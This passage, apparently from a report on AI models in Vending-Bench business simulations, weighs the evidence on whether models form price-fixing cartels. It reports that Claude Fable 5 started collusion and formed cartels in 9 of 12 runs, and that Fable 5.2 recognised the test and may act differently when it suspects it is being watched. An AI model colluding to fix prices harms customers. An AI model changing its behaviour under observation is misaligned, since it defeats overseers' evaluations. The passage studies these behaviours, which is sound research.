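Four games are too few to conclude that these models won't collude. If they formed a cartel in half of all games, four games without one would occur one time in sixteen. The thirty rejections are better evidence about Opus 5.5, although they come from a few runs and so aren't independent. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also faced different competitors, and a cartel needs more than one willing member. Newer models haven't consistently colluded less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less collusion in Opus 4.8 than in earlier models. But in Andon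 Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate collusion, and in other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), relays Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version of the simulation and remembered details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier went out of business, the model took it for a trap. Fable 5.2 did not play in the September games, so this doesn't explain why no cartels formed there. A model that suspects a test might refuse to fix prices because it expects someone to be watching, or agree because it believes no real customer will pay.
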